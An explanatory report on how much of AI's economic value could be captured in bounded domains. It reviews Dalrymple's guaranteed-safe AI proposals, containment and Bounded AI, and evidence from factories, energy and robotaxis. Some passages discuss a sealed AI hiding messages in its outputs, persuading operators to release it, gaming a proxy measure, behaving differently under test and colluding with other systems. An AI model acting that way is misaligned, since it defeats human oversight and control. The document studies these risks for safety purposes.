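# How much of AI's economic and strategic value lies in bounded domains

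## The proposal to keep AI inside bounded domains, and the objection to it

One proposal for making powerful artificial intelligence (AI) safe is a domain restriction, a rule that such AI may act autonomously only in bounded domains. A bounded domain is a setting whose inputs, outputs and hazards people can describe well enough, or engineer tightly enough, to check a system's behaviour against a written model. The usual candidates are factories, power systems, warehouses and automated laboratories. Open-ended work, such as negotiation, management or advice, has surroundings, goals or acceptable results that nobody can fully write down in advance. The main objection to a domain restriction is that it gives up most of AI's value, so nobody will choose it. Testing this objection requires estimating the bounded share, the fraction of AI's total value that people could obtain in bounded domains.

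The case for restricting AI to bounded domains begins with the limits of testing. Developers judge a new model largely by putting a long list of questions to it or asking skilled people to provoke it into bad behaviour. These tests can show that a fault exists, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that there are none, because users may try something the testers did not, and a capable system might behave differently when it detects a test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers, points out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper calls for a stated limit on the probability of harm and an argument for it that outsiders can check, as regulators already expect of aircraft and nuclear plants. Making that argument requires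 first describing the setting, so the proposal favours settings that people can describe.

### A factory that makes only masks

David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, ran a research programme on these methods at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) until 2026. In a podcast interview that year, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he described a superintelligent AI managing a factory that builds further factories, which then make protective equipment against pandemics. Inspectors would have to establish that the robots make masks and cannot make drones, but they would not have to understand the AI's reasoning or judge whether a genetic sequence belongs to a dangerous virus. The factories' output would be limited to masks however capable the AI was.

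To establish even that much, the inspectors need a formal specification, which is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what a system must and must not do. For the mask factory, it might require that every object on the loading dock match the approved design within a given tolerance, and that the yearly chance of a robot injuring a worker stay below a given figure. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), which set out the ARIA programme, expresses the second requirement in general form as an upper limit on the probability that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

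A computer cannot interpret a specification about injuries without some account of robots, workers and how they collide. The world model supplies this account as an explicit mathematical description of how the domain behaves, against which engineers prove their safety claims. It should let them prove limits on what might happen, rather than forecast what will. Dalrymple gives the example of proving that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. The model can also leave human behaviour unspecified. Nobody can predict a worker's route across the factory floor, so the model may permit every route a walking person could take, and the proof must then hold for all of them. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose it for human behaviour in general.

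Such a proof depends on the accuracy of the world model, and the paper gives a formula for how much model error weakens the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a controller proved to meet its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per step and 100,000 steps, the guarantee is about 90%, which is poor for a nuclear plant. Engineers can reduce ε when they build the surroundings themselves, since fences, locked doors and standard feedstock remove many of the ways the model could be wrong, but they have no such control over a marketplace or a courtroom.

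The last piece is the gatekeeper, a checking system that lets another AI's outputs or actions through only if they meet the specification. In Dalrymple's design, adapted versions of a powerful model help people write the world model, search for proofs, and train a controller that is simple enough to verify. A small program then checks the proof. Checking a proof can be easy even when finding it is enormously hard, and the position paper estimates that a few hundred lines of human-written code would be enough for the checker. The inspectors therefore don't have to trust the AI or follow its proof, but they do have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, and mistakes in the last two are likely to go unnoticed. During operation, monitors compare incoming readings with the world model's assumptions and hand control to a simpler backup when the two diverge.

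*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a framework that extends beyond bounded domains, with worked examples that include code translation, household robots, medical diagnosis and climate stabilisation. It describes specifications as routine for drone and robot controllers but harder to write for more open settings. Its example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the listener's life, and people disagree about what harm is. Engineers can substitute something easier to measure, but a system that optimises strongly for the substitute will tend to find advice that satisfies the measure and still does harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help people write better specifications, so the range of domains where strong guarantees are possible may well grow. If such guarantees prove obtainable only in bounded settings,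 their programme reduces to a domain restriction.

### Three versions of the restriction

People can mean quite different things by keeping AI inside bounded domains, and the differences decide how much value they give up.

The mildest version, the domain restriction proper, limits where AI may act autonomously. A company may leave an AI in sole charge of the mask line, but it may not let an AI negotiate and sign its supply contracts unattended. People may still use general AI under supervision, so a purchasing manager can ask a general model to draft the contract, then read and sign it herself. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026 revision of the ARIA document) draws a related line inside bounded domains, between certified decision support, where a planning tool recommends and people decide, and closed-loop automation, where a controller acts by itself with a monitor and a backup. The autonomy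 limit gives up the extra value of removing the person, and the size of that loss depends on how closely the person must review the AI's actions. If one click can approve a thousand actions, little value is lost, but the rule also provides little protection.

Another version limits the capabilities of the system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an agent that learns only mathematics and computer science, interacts only with a theorem prover (a program that checks formal proofs), and can do nothing except add to a library of proven facts. It knows very little about the physical world and never takes an action that meaningfully affects it, which leaves little room for seeking power. If the rule covers only systems that act alone, people can keep their general assistants, and the result resembles the autonomy limit. If it covers all powerful AI, people lose those assistants, even supervised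 ones, because the general models behind them could not be built. Even the theorem-proving design depends on general technology, because it uses capable language models to collect the mathematical literature and translate it into formal statements.

Under containment, developers build a general model of any strength, seal it off, and release only products that have passed a check. Dalrymple compares the model to uranium inside an engineered vessel. His *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) proposed specifying only the absence of catastrophe and perhaps a handful of bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water. In replies to readers, he explained that operators would accept only a much smaller controller from the sealed model, together with an argument that it satisfies the specification. If the argument falls short, the controller stays inside and the project fails without doing damage.

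One difficulty is that a very capable system might hide something in a product that passes every check, such as a message engraved in the pattern of a mask. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple answers that operators should pose only problems with a single correct solution. They would ask for a mask of a given cost, weight and filtering efficiency, then for the smoothest such shape, then for the most uniform curvature, and so on through perhaps fifty tie-breaking criteria until one design remains. The system can then only deliver that design or withhold it. This restriction makes the range of possible tasks much narrower. His estimate that work of this kind generates 5 to 12% of GDP applies to containment with unique answers, not to the milder autonomy limit.

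Containment also rules out ordinary conversation with the sealed model, because the model might persuade its operators to release it. People would lose supervised use of the strongest AI but could keep supervised use of weaker general models outside containment. Dalrymple's plan, for example, relies on assistants no smarter than humans to help draft the specifications.

The versions of the proposal could differ widely in how much of AI's value they keep. Suppose, for illustration, that unrestricted AI would be worth 100 units a year, with 20 from systems acting alone in bounded domains, 30 from systems acting alone in open-ended work, and 50 from people using general AI under their own supervision. The autonomy limit keeps 70, plus whatever part of the 30 people can recover by supervising. A capability limit on all powerful AI keeps about 20. Containment keeps at most 20 from checked products,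 or up to 45 in total if weaker assistants outside containment can deliver half of the supervised value. In this example, the objection that a restriction gives up most of AI's value holds for the capability limit and containment, but not for the autonomy limit.

### The objection as two claims

The objection is that most of AI's value lies outside bounded domains, so developers and governments will refuse a restriction that forfeits it. Dalrymple encountered both parts of this objection while planning the ARIA programme. He reports a common view that systems with quantitative guarantees would take too long to build and be worth too little compared with using the most advanced models directly. He also reports the view that "no one would really use them", because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead.

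The claim about behaviour needs its own argument, because the choice between a restricted and an unrestricted path doesn't depend only on the value forgone. It also depends on how long the restriction lasts. Dalrymple considers a case in which restricted AI yields 16.9% of the unconstrained value for ten years and the full value after that. At his discount rate of 5.33% a year, the years after the first ten contribute about 59% of the unrestricted path's present value, and the restricted decade adds about 7%. The restricted path is therefore worth about 66% of the unrestricted one, even though it gives up five-sixths of the value in each year of the decade. Anyone who put the risk of a ruinous accident on the unrestricted path above roughly one in three, and thought the restricted path free of that risk, would do better to accept the restriction.

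The figures come from a proponent's modelling choices, and a permanent restriction would look far worse. Even if bounded domains hold a large share of the value, so that a state would give up very little, it might refuse the restriction if it expected a rival to break it and gain a decisive lead. Dalrymple's change of mind fits this pattern. By 2026 he still thought containment was technically possible, but he had given up on a coordinated restriction, mainly because of the race with China and a falling sense of danger.

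### What counts as value

Statements about most of AI's value also often don't specify the kind of value. Value added is the worth of an industry's output minus what it buys from other industries. The sum across all industries is GDP, apart from taxes and subsidies on products. Cost saving is the drop in the cost of producing the same output, as when the factory uses less electricity per mask. Developer revenue is what customers pay the companies that build and sell AI. Benefit to users is what AI is worth to its users beyond the price they pay. Strategic value is advantage over rivals in military strength, security or influence, rather than wealth.

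These measures can rank the same uses of AI in opposite orders. A free chat assistant may benefit its users greatly while earning its developer little and adding very little to GDP. The mask factory would be a minor manufacturer by value added, yet a government in a pandemic might pay almost anything for it. Mixing the measures also produces false comparisons. Dalrymple suggested that a restricted path could win support if it delivered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value. That threshold is not equivalent to the lower end of his 5 to 12% of GDP, because the first is a share of what AI could add and the second is a share of everything the economy already produces.

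An estimate of the bounded share has to begin by sorting work into bounded and open-ended, because every later figure depends on that division. The gains from AI on each side can then be measured, using one measure of value at a time, and added up across the economy. The total needs a correction for growth, because the tasks that AI makes cheap tend to shrink as a share of spending, while scarce tasks limit growth in the rest of the economy. The estimate must then account for rivalry between states, since governments may value a small industrial or military gain far above its market price. One can then judge whether a share of the estimated size would lead developers and governments to accept or refuse restricting AI to bounded domains.

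## How to tell bounded work from open-ended work

Sorting begins with a single task, described by what the system receives, what it produces and who acts on the result. Setting the output of every power station for the next five minutes is a task. Electricity supply is an industry that contains thousands of tasks, many of them nothing like dispatch. Five questions help to sort a task:

1. Can people state which results are acceptable, precisely enough that different experts would accept the same ones?
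2. Do people understand the surroundings well enough to model how they respond, and can they measure them?
3. Can people list the serious hazards, audit that list, and step in before harm spreads?
4. Can the system act only inside the domain, and release only products of a known kind?
5. Does exactly one result count as correct?

*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on what makes a good test problem for AI, offers a practical check for the question about results. Two experts read the description of a task, and each writes a program that checks solutions. If the description is complete, any solution that passes one program also passes the other. Two grid engineers asked to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any line would write programs that agree, but two lawyers asked to recognise good advice on settling a case probably would not.

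The other questions draw on three attempts to define which work is suitable for safe AI: criteria from ARIA, a much narrower test from Dalrymple, and a looser proposal called Bounded AI.

### ARIA's seven criteria

In August 2024 Dalrymple's ARIA programme invited teams to apply for £5.4 million to prepare its methods for use in safety-critical industries. The call listed seven criteria for areas that would suit a demonstration within the programme's four years, but only some of them concern whether an area is bounded.

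The criterion closest to boundedness is that the area be known in principle, meaning that its main difficulty is not an unsolved scientific problem. Such a problem would show up as a lack of scientific consensus about how the system behaves or as trouble measuring it in enough detail. A system can have many moving parts and still meet the criterion, as a power grid does, because its thousands of generators and lines all obey well-understood physics. Persuasion fails the criterion because there is no agreed model of why people change their minds. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that science already has the right models at the scale of human infrastructure, though not all in a form that computers can use.

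An area must also be predictable in principle, meaning that small errors in measuring its starting state don't make the forecast useless. In a chaotic system these errors grow exponentially, so better instruments help only a little. If errors double every two days, measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by less than a week. This criterion matters for boundedness, but some safety claims don't require it. For example, a proof that a wind farm can survive any storm up to a given strength doesn't depend on forecasting the storm.

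Applicants needed data free of systemic bias, a reason to think that language models would not introduce any, or a plan to prevent the system from encoding and amplifying it. This requirement bears on boundedness only when bias makes the world model or the specification wrong. Hospital records, for example, show who received treatment, which may differ from who needed it. Engineers could prove a triage system correct against those records, and it could still repeat the old pattern of treatment.

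Two further criteria give indirect evidence that work is bounded. The first is a scalable problem family, which lets researchers start with a small instance, such as a five-node grid, and work up to a national one. The second is an existing baseline, an approximate or costly method that operators already use and researchers can compare with the new one. If the current method is a controller built on equations, engineers have already written much of the model. But a unique plant with no smaller versions and no predecessor could still be easy to describe.

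The requirements of high trust and large-scale relevance apply only to the demonstration. High trust identifies industries where unreliability keeps AI out, so it shows where guarantees are needed, not whether they can be obtained. Psychotherapy, for example, needs a great deal of trust but is hard to specify, while a machine that sorts empty bottles needs little trust and is easy to specify. Large-scale relevance means that success would be worth billions of pounds, or hundreds of millions of pounds a year in Ammann's 2026 revision of the programme. That change makes no task more or less bounded. Sorting work by a value threshold would also distort any estimate of the bounded share by classing small but fully describable tasks as open-ended.

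None of the seven criteria concerns whether a system's actions stay inside the domain or whether anyone can define a good result, so ARIA's list of possible areas is not limited to bounded domains. It ranges from power dispatch and railway signals to long-term research portfolios and personalised school curricula. The call described verified software as highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper but left it out because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. By 2026 Ammann had made cybersecurity the initial focus. For scientific modelling, such as epidemiology or macroeconomics, her revision states that the goal is not certified autonomy and that the checks may have to establish consistency instead of correctness.

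### Problems with one answer

Dalrymple's own test is much narrower, because it admits only the single-answer problems that he would pose to a sealed superintelligence. *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* gives an example of the danger he wanted to exclude. Someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list and a proof that it sorts correctly. The AI supplies a program that sorts the list and also starts a nuclear war. The proof is still valid, because the request covered only sorting.

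Information theory gives a measure of the room for such additions. If a specification accepts N different answers, the solver can convey up to log₂ N bits by choosing among them. If a million mask designs satisfy the specification, that is about 20 bits, enough for two or three characters of text. A thousand such orders allow about 20,000 bits, or roughly a page. If only one answer is acceptable, the solver can convey information only by withholding that answer. The two-expert check is less demanding because it requires only that both experts accept the same answers, however many there are.

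Tie-breaking criteria can reduce a large set of acceptable answers to one, but the AI must then prove that its answer beats all the others. Some of these proofs are much harder than others. When the costs of a power schedule form a bowl with one lowest point, a short calculation can confirm that no other schedule is cheaper. For programs, a rule such as "the shortest, then the first in alphabetical order" always picks a single winner, but proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, which is infeasible for software of any substantial size.

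*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) applies the same idea to an AI that only estimates how likely an answer is to be true. Given the AI's model of the world, each question has one correct probability, so an ideal system could not choose between answers to influence events. The paper acknowledges that a trained network only approximates this ideal. With Dalrymple's proof checker, by contrast, the guarantee would not depend on how well training had gone.

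A problem with a unique answer can still be dangerous. For example, a murderer could use the correct answer to "Which compound in this catalogue is the most poisonous?" The test prevents the solver from adding anything to its answer, but people still have to judge whether the problem is safe to pose.

### Enough capability and contained effects

Mateusz takes a looser approach in *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 proposal written at the research group Convergence Analysis. It treats each capability of an AI system as one dimension of a space and marks two thresholds in it. Systems above the lower threshold are capable enough to deliver a significant part of the benefits of superintelligence. Systems above the upper one have combined capabilities that could cause a catastrophe nobody could interrupt. A Bounded AI lies between the two, in what the proposal calls the Goldilocks zone.

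Designers would also have to estimate how large the system's effects could become and how easily operators could interrupt them, inside and outside the domain. The limits must be tighter outside the domain, where people have less control. For example, a laboratory assistant might search for drug candidates and test them on tissue samples. It needs to understand the literature and design experiments, but it must lack a good model of human psychology and the computing skills to copy itself elsewhere. A person or a simpler automated system approves each experiment before it runs.

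This division of capabilities seems plausible for the laboratory assistant but much less so for the software agent, another of the examples, which must write good software yet be unable to plant a backdoor deliberately. A programmer who knows how to close a security hole also knows how to leave one open. Mateusz accepts that beneficial and harmful capabilities often overlap, and calls a domain high-risk when they are hard to separate. Examples include self-driving cars, medical research and psychotherapy. The proposal leaves open whether the Goldilocks zone exists. Its evidence that AI can have some capabilities without others comes from early 2025 models, such as one that answered doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses optimally, and Mateusz acknowledges that such gaps may not last.

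Interruption works only if operators notice the harm while they can still prevent it. They can shut down a slow chemical process, but a driver can't take over a car half a second before a collision.

### Three widths of bounded domain

These proposals suggest three definitions of bounded work, each wider than the one before.

Under the strict definition, a task is bounded only if the answer to all five questions is yes. It must have a unique correct answer, and people must be able to audit the hazards.

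The middle width covers engineered facilities with auditable hazards and allows many acceptable results. To qualify, a task must meet the conditions in the first four questions. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple similarly said that any safety case requires humans to be able to reliably audit the specification of what counts as a hazard. The mask factory belongs here when its specification allows some variation between masks. For software, an isolated computer can serve as the engineered facility.

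The wide width covers any system that can act only within one domain, even if nobody can fully model the domain or define a good result. Only the question about actions and products needs a yes. Bengio and colleagues describe agents of this kind, such as one that can only drive a car or only operate a drug-discovery robot. They argue that limits on capability might make the risk small enough for safe operation but would not eliminate it, and that narrow systems could collude with one another. The wide width leaves out the capability ceiling of the Bounded AI proposal, because a ceiling describes a system and cannot be used to sort tasks.

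The table applies the three widths to twelve tasks. The verdicts are judgements based on the definitions, and better engineering could change several of them.

| Task | Strict | Middle | Wide | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid dispatch | Yes, with tie-breakers | Yes | Yes | Engineers know the physics and can define the cheapest safe schedule |
| Chip fabrication | Some machine settings | Yes | Yes | The plant is closed and full of sensors, but many recipes may work |
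| Warehouse picking | Routes only | Yes, if people stay out of the aisles | Yes | A shortest route is easier to define than a best grip |
| Driving in a mapped area | No | No | Yes | The map limits where the car goes but not what pedestrians do |
| Running a chemistry robot | No | Yes, for approved reactions | Yes | Unfamiliar products are the main hazard |
| Choosing research questions | No | No | No | Experts disagree about which question is best |
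| Writing specified software | Rarely | Yes, if the specification limits side effects | Yes | Many programs meet the same specification |
| Writing unspecified software | No | No | Only if the program stays isolated | Nobody has fully stated what the program should do |
| Customer service | No | No | Only fixed actions, such as refunds | Free conversation has no fixed set of results |
| Legal advice | No | No | No | Good advice depends on the client's aims and on other people's reactions |
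| Advertising | No | No | No | The intended product is a change in what people want |
| Military planning | No | No | No | An opponent tries to break the assumptions of any model |

Only grid dispatch fully passes the strict test. Five tasks pass the middle test, and six pass the wide one, with two more passing in part. These counts don't measure the share of value in bounded work, which depends on how much AI can add to each task.

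Driving shows most clearly why it matters how wide a definition we choose. Bengio and colleagues use it as an example of an agent with limited actions, while Mateusz lists it as a high-risk domain. Both descriptions fit, because a system that can only steer cars around one city has little chance of seizing power but can still kill a pedestrian. The wide definition may be enough if the domain restriction is mainly meant to prevent a loss of control over AI, but a provable limit on injuries would require the middle one, which might mean asking the city to give the cars a lane that pedestrians cannot enter.

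### Specified and unspecified software

Software work can be bounded or open-ended because some programs come with a complete statement of what they must do and most don't. A formal specification usually consists of a condition on the input and a condition on the output. For a sorting program, the input may be any list of numbers, and the output must contain the same numbers in ascending order. Small omissions matter, because if the output only had to be in ascending order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the specification.

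A specification of this form also doesn't restrict side effects, so the sorting program in the earlier example could meet its specification and still start a war. Specified software therefore almost always fails the strict test. It passes the middle test if the specification also rules out other behaviour, or if the program runs on a machine where it can do nothing else.

People can turn an unspecified program into a specified one by writing down what they want it to do, and AI may do some of the writing. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) is a test environment in which AI agents fill in the input and output conditions for programming problems and try them on sample cases. Someone still has to confirm that the conditions match what was intended. If nobody can, the program remains unspecified in practice, even if its conditions look formal.

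Ordinary requests often leave gaps that skill in formal specification cannot fill. *SpecGuard* (2026) examines 349 tasks whose issue reports conflict with their tests, drawn from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real software projects. In 72% of them the disputed test checks behaviour that the report describes, and in 13% it checks closely related behaviour that the report omits. In the remaining 15% no requirement in the report would settle the dispute, so a faithful specification of the report need not settle it either. The 15% figure may be too high for software in general, because the sample contains only tasks with conflicts, or too low, because a report about an existing program is usually more definite than a request for a new product.

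A computer can't always check a program against its specification, even when the specification is clear. On algorithm-heavy tasks, the automated method in *SpecGuard* reached no conclusion in 68.9% of cases, although it gave a wrong verdict in only 2.2%.

### Two common sorting errors

A frequent mistake is to count a whole industry as bounded when only some of its tasks are. Suppose an electricity company produces 100 units of value added, with 30 from dispatch and plant control, 45 from field repairs, and 25 from sales, planning and dealings with regulators. If only dispatch and plant control are bounded, counting the whole company would overstate its bounded value added more than threefold. It is just as easy to overlook bounded tasks in open-ended fields such as legal advice and military planning. Working out the last day to file an appeal often has one correct answer, and fitting a given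 cargo into the fewest aircraft is a well-defined problem.

A better method is to score individual tasks, as *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) does on eight dimensions from 1 to 10. One dimension is how easily results can be checked. Work scores lowest if only rare experts can judge it, they disagree, and there is no finished product to inspect. It scores highest if a program can check it with complete certainty. Another dimension is how faithfully and cheaply a computer can simulate the task's environment. The scores estimate how easily AI could learn a task by practice, not whether people could restrict it safely. A simulator good enough for training might still omit a rare hazard that a world model for a safety proof would have to include.

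A domain can also be physical without being bounded. A robot that cares for an elderly person at home handles solid objects, but its surroundings change constantly and good care is hard to define. A compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, does no physical work, yet engineers can specify its job exactly. Ammann includes compilers and cryptographic libraries among the example domains for verification.

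Physical confinement also limits a machine's movements more reliably than it limits the effects of its products. The laboratory assistant in Mateusz's example could stay in a locked room and still discover a drug with disastrous effects, so the proposal adds thorough animal and human trials. A closed laboratory that makes one approved vaccine falls within the middle width. If the same robots began to invent new molecules there, people would need a separate way to check everything that came out.

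## What AI has gained in factories, power systems and transport

Factories, power grids and mapped roads contain many of the tasks closest to bounded work, and companies have been automating them for decades. The best evidence on the gains comes from surveys of firms, live trials and crash records that outsiders can check. The gains in companies' own announcements and forecasts for 2035 are often larger but have less evidence behind them.

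### Robots in factories

Conventional industrial robots, such as welding arms that repeat a programmed movement behind a fence, have the longest record. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a review of research, notes that they suited repetitive work in structured settings, and that most of the evidence still concerns them because general-purpose humanoid robots are too new. The results from conventional robots therefore show what automation gains where engineers have already adapted the surroundings to the machine.

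The economist Michael Koch and his co-authors followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. They compared changes at firms that adopted robots with changes at firms that did not, giving more weight to non-adopters that resembled the adopters. Within four years, robots raised output by 20–25%, while labour's share of costs fell by 5–7 percentage points. Adopters also ended up with about 10% more jobs. The increases in output and jobs imply that each unit of output needed roughly 8–12% less labour.

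The comparison probably overstates what robots added to the industry as a whole, because adopters took customers from the firms in the comparison group. VoxEU's *Robots and firms*, the team's own summary, reports that non-adopting firms lose 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of industry sales rises from zero to half. Firms may also buy robots because they already expect to grow, and reweighting cannot fully correct for expectations missing from the data.

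Studies of whole regions and countries give mixed results on employment. The review cites an estimate that each additional robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs, while total local employment held steady because services hired more people. Much of the decline in manufacturing jobs came from fewer young people entering the sector. In Japan, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito found that cheaper robots increased both robot use and employment in the industries that adopted them. Robots can reduce the labour needed per unit, but a firm can still employ more people if its output grows enough.

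### AI in factories

The record is much weaker for AI that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions about production. Using a mandatory US Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 establishments, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. The figure was far lower after weighting plants by how intensively they used AI.

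In a companion study, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) linked surveys for 2017 and 2021 to performance records for tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Their main measure was total factor productivity, or output relative to all the labour, equipment and materials used. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in the team's index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity, after the team controlled for many other differences between plants.

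The team then tried to separate cause from effect by looking at plants whose use of AI depended on whether they had the necessary skills. They estimated a loss of about 44% for those plants. McElheran and colleagues don't treat that figure as typical, because it leaves out digitally advanced plants, which would have adopted AI anyway and were better prepared. The method also assumes that a shortage of AI skills affects productivity only through the use of AI, which is hard to guarantee. The smaller loss seems the safer guide to an ordinary plant.

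The records also indicate where the losses came from. Plants that adopted AI built up more half-finished stock, bought more robots and shed workers in the short term. Many older plants also dropped structured management practices that had worked well, which explains roughly half of their productivity loss. Plants that got through the early period tended to grow faster afterwards. This pattern of early losses and later growth is called a productivity J-curve. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use went with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021.

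The performance data stop in 2022, so they are weak evidence about the AI that factories can buy today. Better models might shorten the early losses, but a plant would still have to move its machines, retrain its staff and change its routines. The figures for later growth also leave out plants that closed.

### Forecasts for power systems and buildings

Most of the large numbers for energy are forecasts, and the main ones come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises countries on energy policy. *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, part of the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, sets out a Widespread Adoption Case for 2035. IEA analysts took AI applications that already work in individual case studies and estimated the effect of using them across whole sectors. They assumed that the industry overcomes many of today's barriers, but allowed for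 regions that lack the digital infrastructure.

Energy Digital's *IEA* and Altiorem's *Energy and AI*, two summaries of the same report, give its figures for buildings and freight.

| Use of AI | Forecast gain |
|---|---|
| Running and maintaining power plants | Up to $110 billion a year by 2035 |
| Getting more from existing power lines | Up to 175 GW of extra capacity |
| Light industry, such as electronics | 8% less energy by 2035 |
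| Heating and cooling of buildings | 300 TWh of electricity a year |
| Road freight | Over 1.5 exajoules by 2035, about 4% of the energy it uses |

The $110 billion saving on power plants looks smaller when spread over the electricity they sell. It comes to about $3.50 per megawatt-hour, or a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour, if world demand is near 32,000 TWh. That total is based on the IEA's projection that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. Demand in 2035 will probably be higher, which would make the saving per unit slightly lower.

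In April 2026, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026) updated the work of the International Energy Agency (IEA). In the summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, equivalent to 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if industry removes the barriers to wider use. Energy companies surveyed by the IEA named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. In energy-intensive industries, better control of production could reduce energy costs by 3–10 percentage points.

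One point in the same summary supports the objection. The IEA expects economic growth from AI to be concentrated in knowledge-intensive services, most of which are open-ended work. It forecasts useful savings in the energy sector but doesn't expect the sector to be the main source of AI's value.

### Cooling and flexible demand

Cooling is one of the few areas of energy control with trials in working buildings. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind and Google reported tests with the building-equipment company Trane at two commercial sites. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions bring a reward. Here the reward was for using less energy while staying within limits on temperature and equipment. The system used about 9% less energy than conventional controls at one site and 13% less at the other. In 2016 Google claimed a much larger saving, up to 40% of the energy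 used to cool its data centres, but that figure comes from a company announcement about its own buildings.

A learned cooling controller saves more energy in a building whose previous controls were badly tuned, so a result from one site may not carry over to the next. The saving also applies only to cooling. If cooling takes a tenth of a data centre's electricity, cutting cooling energy by 40% reduces total use by 4%.

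Flexible demand means shifting electricity use to times when the grid has power to spare, for example by charging cars overnight. Network companies build cables for the busiest hours, so shifting demand reduces the need for new ones. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project linked to Dalrymple's programme at ARIA, cites an IEA initiative's estimate that such flexibility could cut the world's network reinforcement costs by $270 billion up to 2040, or about $18 billion a year over fifteen years. This is the value of flexibility itself, and grid operators could get some of it with simpler methods than AI.

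Central control becomes impractical with millions of cars, batteries and heat pumps, so the Oxford group trains many small AI agents to coordinate. The group says system operators do not adopt this kind of learning because it lacks safety guarantees. This gives some support to the domain restriction. In an industry where one fault can black out a city, a gatekeeper might add to the value of AI by making operators willing to use it.

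### Why replacing labour usually saves more than better control

The net saving from any use of AI is roughly the cost it affects multiplied by the fraction of that cost it saves, minus the cost of the system. Better control usually affects a large cost but saves a small fraction of it, because engineers have already spent decades tuning kilns, boilers and refineries. Chemistry also sets a minimum on the heat that some of them need, and AI can close only part of the gap between present practice and that minimum.

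Labour has no such physical minimum. If a robot can do a whole job, the company saves the entire wage and pays for the robot instead. But a robot that does 90% of a job may still need someone beside it for the rest.

Suppose a cement works and an electronics assembler each spend $200 million a year. The figures below are invented for illustration, except the assembler's 8% energy saving, which is the IEA's figure for light industry.

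| | Cement works | Electronics assembler |
|---|---|---|
| Energy bill | $60 million | $4 million |
| Wages | $20 million | $50 million |
| Saving from better control | 5% of energy, $3 million | 8% of energy, $0.3 million |
| Wages saved if robots do half the work | $10 million | $25 million |
| Yearly cost of the robots | $6 million | $10 million |
| Net saving from robots | $4 million | $15 million |

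Better control saves the cement works 1.5% of its costs, almost as much as the robots do. If its profit is $10 million, the extra $3 million raises it by 30%, so small savings matter in industries with thin margins. For the assembler, control saves less than 0.2% of costs and robots save 7.5%. Replacing labour therefore matters most in industries with large wage bills, provided that robots can handle the products.

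Changeover costs can offset much of the smaller gain. If sensors and software cost the cement works $5 million, they pay for themselves in 20 months. A temporary productivity loss of 1.33%, the average that McElheran and colleagues measured for one step up in AI use, would cost the plant about $2.7 million over a year, nearly a full year's savings.

Warehouses have made both kinds of gain. Mobile robots save labour by carrying shelves to workers who would otherwise walk to them, and routing software shortens the robots' journeys. Amazon said in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and that a new AI model would cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. This is the company's own claim, and a 10% cut in travel time saves much less than 10% of the cost of running a warehouse. People still pick many items by hand because robots find it hard to grasp thousands of different objects.

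In road freight, Altiorem reports that careful driving with AI advice can save 2–10% of fuel and that autonomous trucks have saved 10–20%. Driverless trucks would also save drivers' wages, which these figures don't include.

### Driverless taxis inside a declared area

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of AI replacing paid labour outside a fenced site. SAE International, an engineering body, classes them as Level 4, meaning they drive themselves without human supervision under certain conditions. The operator declares the roads and conditions in advance. Driving in a mapped area passes only the wide test for bounded domains.

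Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs by far the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, while Electrek put Tesla's total at 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July. In September 2026 Waymo operated in 15 large American cities and gave more than half a million paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026). Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reports Bloomberg's estimates of its fleet and service area in each city, which range from more than 1,200 cars over at least 860 square kilometres around San Francisco to a few dozen cars over 155 square kilometres in Denver.

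Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed data from California's regulator for the third quarter of 2026, when Waymo's cars gave 4.08 million rides and drove 33.3 million miles. No passenger was on board for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. The average passenger trip was 4.25 miles, but the cars drove about eight miles per ride. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or may have been moving cars to prepare for new areas.

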